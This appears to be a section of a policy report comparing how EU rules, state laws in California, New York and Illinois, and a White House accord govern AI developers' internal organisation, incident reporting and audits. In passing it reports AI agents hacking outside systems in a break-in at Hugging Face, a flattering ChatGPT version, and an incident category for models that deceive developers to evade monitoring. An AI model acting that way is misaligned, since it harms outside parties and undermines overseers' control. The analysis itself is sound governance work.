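Barkett and colleagues admit that AI differs from aviation and spaceflight in ways that weaken their comparison. An engineer can take an O-ring out of a booster and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, which gives airlines time to learn from small faults, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. They add that AI companies know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and employ many people to study them. It is uncertain whether that awareness protects them, since the O-ring engineers also knew about their problem.

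Pilots also have a stronger reason to report a fault than most AI engineers do, because they are on the plane. And much of what makes aviation safe lies outside the companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is independent of both the industry and the FAA, and pilots and mechanics can report mistakes anonymously to a national system that doesn't assign blame. An AI developer that copies only the airlines' internal structures would lack these outside safeguards.

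Adding structures can also make an organisation harder to understand. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether extra controls prevent accidents in complex systems or cause new ones, for example when two teams each rely on the other's safeguard. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who argues that a control helps if analysts derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. An AI developer following this approach would work out which decisions could lead to a serious accident, and who could stop each one, before adding another committee.

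## What do laws and pledges now require of the organisation?

AI companies chose most of their internal structures themselves and can drop them. But since 2025 the European Union and three American states have made some of these structures compulsory, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would adopt others. Most of the new rules require a company to write down how it governs itself, report serious incidents or let an outsider check its work. None appears to require a company to give anyone independent of the people who launch products the power to stop a release.

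| Instrument and start date | Duties about the model | Duties about the organisation | Who checks, and the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice: duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect the weights | Assign responsibility and resources, promote a healthy risk culture, report incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
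| California's SB 53: January 2026 | Set danger thresholds, assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Describe internal governance, give staff an anonymous channel, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: January 2027 | Much as in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State authorities; $1 million for a first violation |
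| Illinois's SB 315: January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit and incident reports within 72 hours | Independent auditor and Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord: signed September 2026, first deadlines in December | Monitor capabilities and alignment, prevent unintended hacking | Set up an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires; no penalty |

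### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains the organisational detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

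Signatories agree to decide who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is adequate. They must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include staff saying in surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and staff using reporting channels that managers act on. This comes closer than the American rules to treating escalation paths as something companies should test. But each company assigns these responsibilities itself, and the person who oversees a risk needn't have the power to delay a launch.

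The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to ask whether its own agents caused an attack gets more time to report it. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began.

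Signatories must normally also have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already shown to be acceptable, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. This requirement concerns tests of the model, so a signatory could meet it without an evaluator asking how the organisation handles warnings from staff.

The Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, and gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company and, more powerfully, order it to restrict or withdraw a model. It has had these powers for only about four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before they began. Even if they had been in force, lawyers could have argued over whether the duties covered the main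 model involved, because they apply to models that a company places on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release that one.

### What California requires

California, New York and Illinois built their frontier AI laws on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first was California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but its heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover a company, such as a bank or airline, that only rents a model.

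A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of the required topics concern the model, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of the weights. Others concern the company, including how it reviews risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, how it responds to incidents, and which governance practices ensure all this happens. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

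The rules on whistleblowers are more demanding. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If a dismissed employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This makes retaliation riskier for a company, whatever its framework contains.

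The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, might therefore get little help from this provision even if his account is accurate.

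SB 53 had been in force for nearly five months when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents using the message board. The law evidently didn't stop the work, and a quarterly report to directors would have been too slow for a problem that became a break-in within seven weeks. There may also have been warnings that left more time to act. On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A quarterly report could have helped with warnings like those, if staff had used the channel.

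### What counts as an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the definition excludes most of the failures that have caused public alarm. An incident counts if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
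- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

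The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the last heading, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the required sense. The flattering version of ChatGPT and the edits to Grok's instructions clearly don't qualify under any heading. The killings at Tumbler Ridge fall below the threshold of 50 and would be hard to fit under the other headings.

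If developers report only disasters, the state will learn little about how to prevent them. Other industries learn mainly from near misses, which are much more common. A high reporting threshold is still a reasonable position, because an office that receives thousands of reports about minor faults may miss a serious one. The public will learn even less than the state, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

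Developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is useful, although a summary wouldn't show who had overruled whom.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A deadline this short forces a company to have staff ready to decide what counts as an incident, which is a small organisational change.

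### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy.

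Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk processes to showing that they operate. The size of that move depends on the auditors. An auditor who reads the framework and checks that a reporting channel exists has confirmed very little. An auditor could instead pick twenty warnings from the past year and trace each one to the person who decided what to do about it. The words "internal controls" seem to allow either approach.

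The law also bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and any pay that depends on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Illinois will collect fees from large developers to run the scheme, and it could plausibly collect the auditors' pay in the same way.

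The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and people harmed by a violation can't sue under it. All three state laws have an uncertain future because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The White House accord

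On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

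Three of the four layers are therefore organisational, a higher proportion than in any of the laws. They also fill gaps, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for internal audit. But the teams, auditors and committee mainly oversee controls on the model. As Mascellino describes them, the layers include neither a protected channel for staff nor a right to stop a release.

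The companies agreed the first dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

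The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by hiring one on 31 December and then receive no findings for years.

The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence, set qualifications or deal with conflicts of interest. The same firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on auditors, but her criticism is right, and anyone can check it against the accord's terms. OpenAI's existing arrangements with METR or Apollo might satisfy the accord, but so might a much weaker contract with a consultancy.

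The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have the government license independent verifiers to assess the governance of very large developers as well as their safeguards, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). OpenAI backs the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

### The case for voluntary commitments

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

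The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. There is no settled method for auditing a frontier developer yet, and a law that fixed one now might force companies to keep using a bad one. Companies can try several methods first, and legislators can copy whichever works. The accord itself mentions possible future laws. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may also let the industry set up its own standards body.

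The companies' record is the main argument against relying on this. Six companies never published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it can do little about a broken promise because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

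California's SB 53 could give the pledges some force, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If a company writes the accord's auditor and board committee into its framework, the Attorney General can act when it fails to provide them, but a company that wants to stay free to drop them will leave them out.

### Better incentives or more documents?

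The fines are too small to change many launch decisions by themselves. In the earlier example of the email assistant, the company expected to save $1 million by launching on time despite a known flaw. If launching also broke its safety framework, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would still leave the company expecting to gain unless it was certain to pay. With Illinois's $3 million for a repeat violation, a one-in-three chance of paying would cancel the gain. Only the European fine grows with the company. At 3% of turnover, it would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, so even a 1-in-300 chance of paying would cancel the gain. These are maximum penalties, and regulators may ask for much less.

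The laws also give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework lets the head of safety stop any launch and requires a drill every quarter, while another's refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The first company breaks its framework if it misses a drill, but the second can hardly break its framework at all and will have an easier audit. California requires companies to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, which makes it more embarrassing to weaken a promise, though this doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start.

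Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests that an audit meant to measure how staff handle warnings may only measure how many forms they complete. Compliance staff would then gain resources, while an engineer with a benchmark to improve would still have little reason to investigate a worrying alert. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, thinks outside evaluations need mandatory fixes and a "clear allocation of responsibilities" to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise".

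Still, some documents change what people do. A director who has received a written report that staff fear a serious danger will find it harder to claim ignorance later. A published audit that lists each deviation lets journalists, customers and courts ask specific questions. An executive who expects an auditor to read the record of a launch decision has a reason to listen to objections before making it. These effects depend on the record stating what was decided and who decided it. The laws' most specific requirements concern thresholds, risk assessments and incidents, so a company can probably comply in full without recording who overruled a warning.
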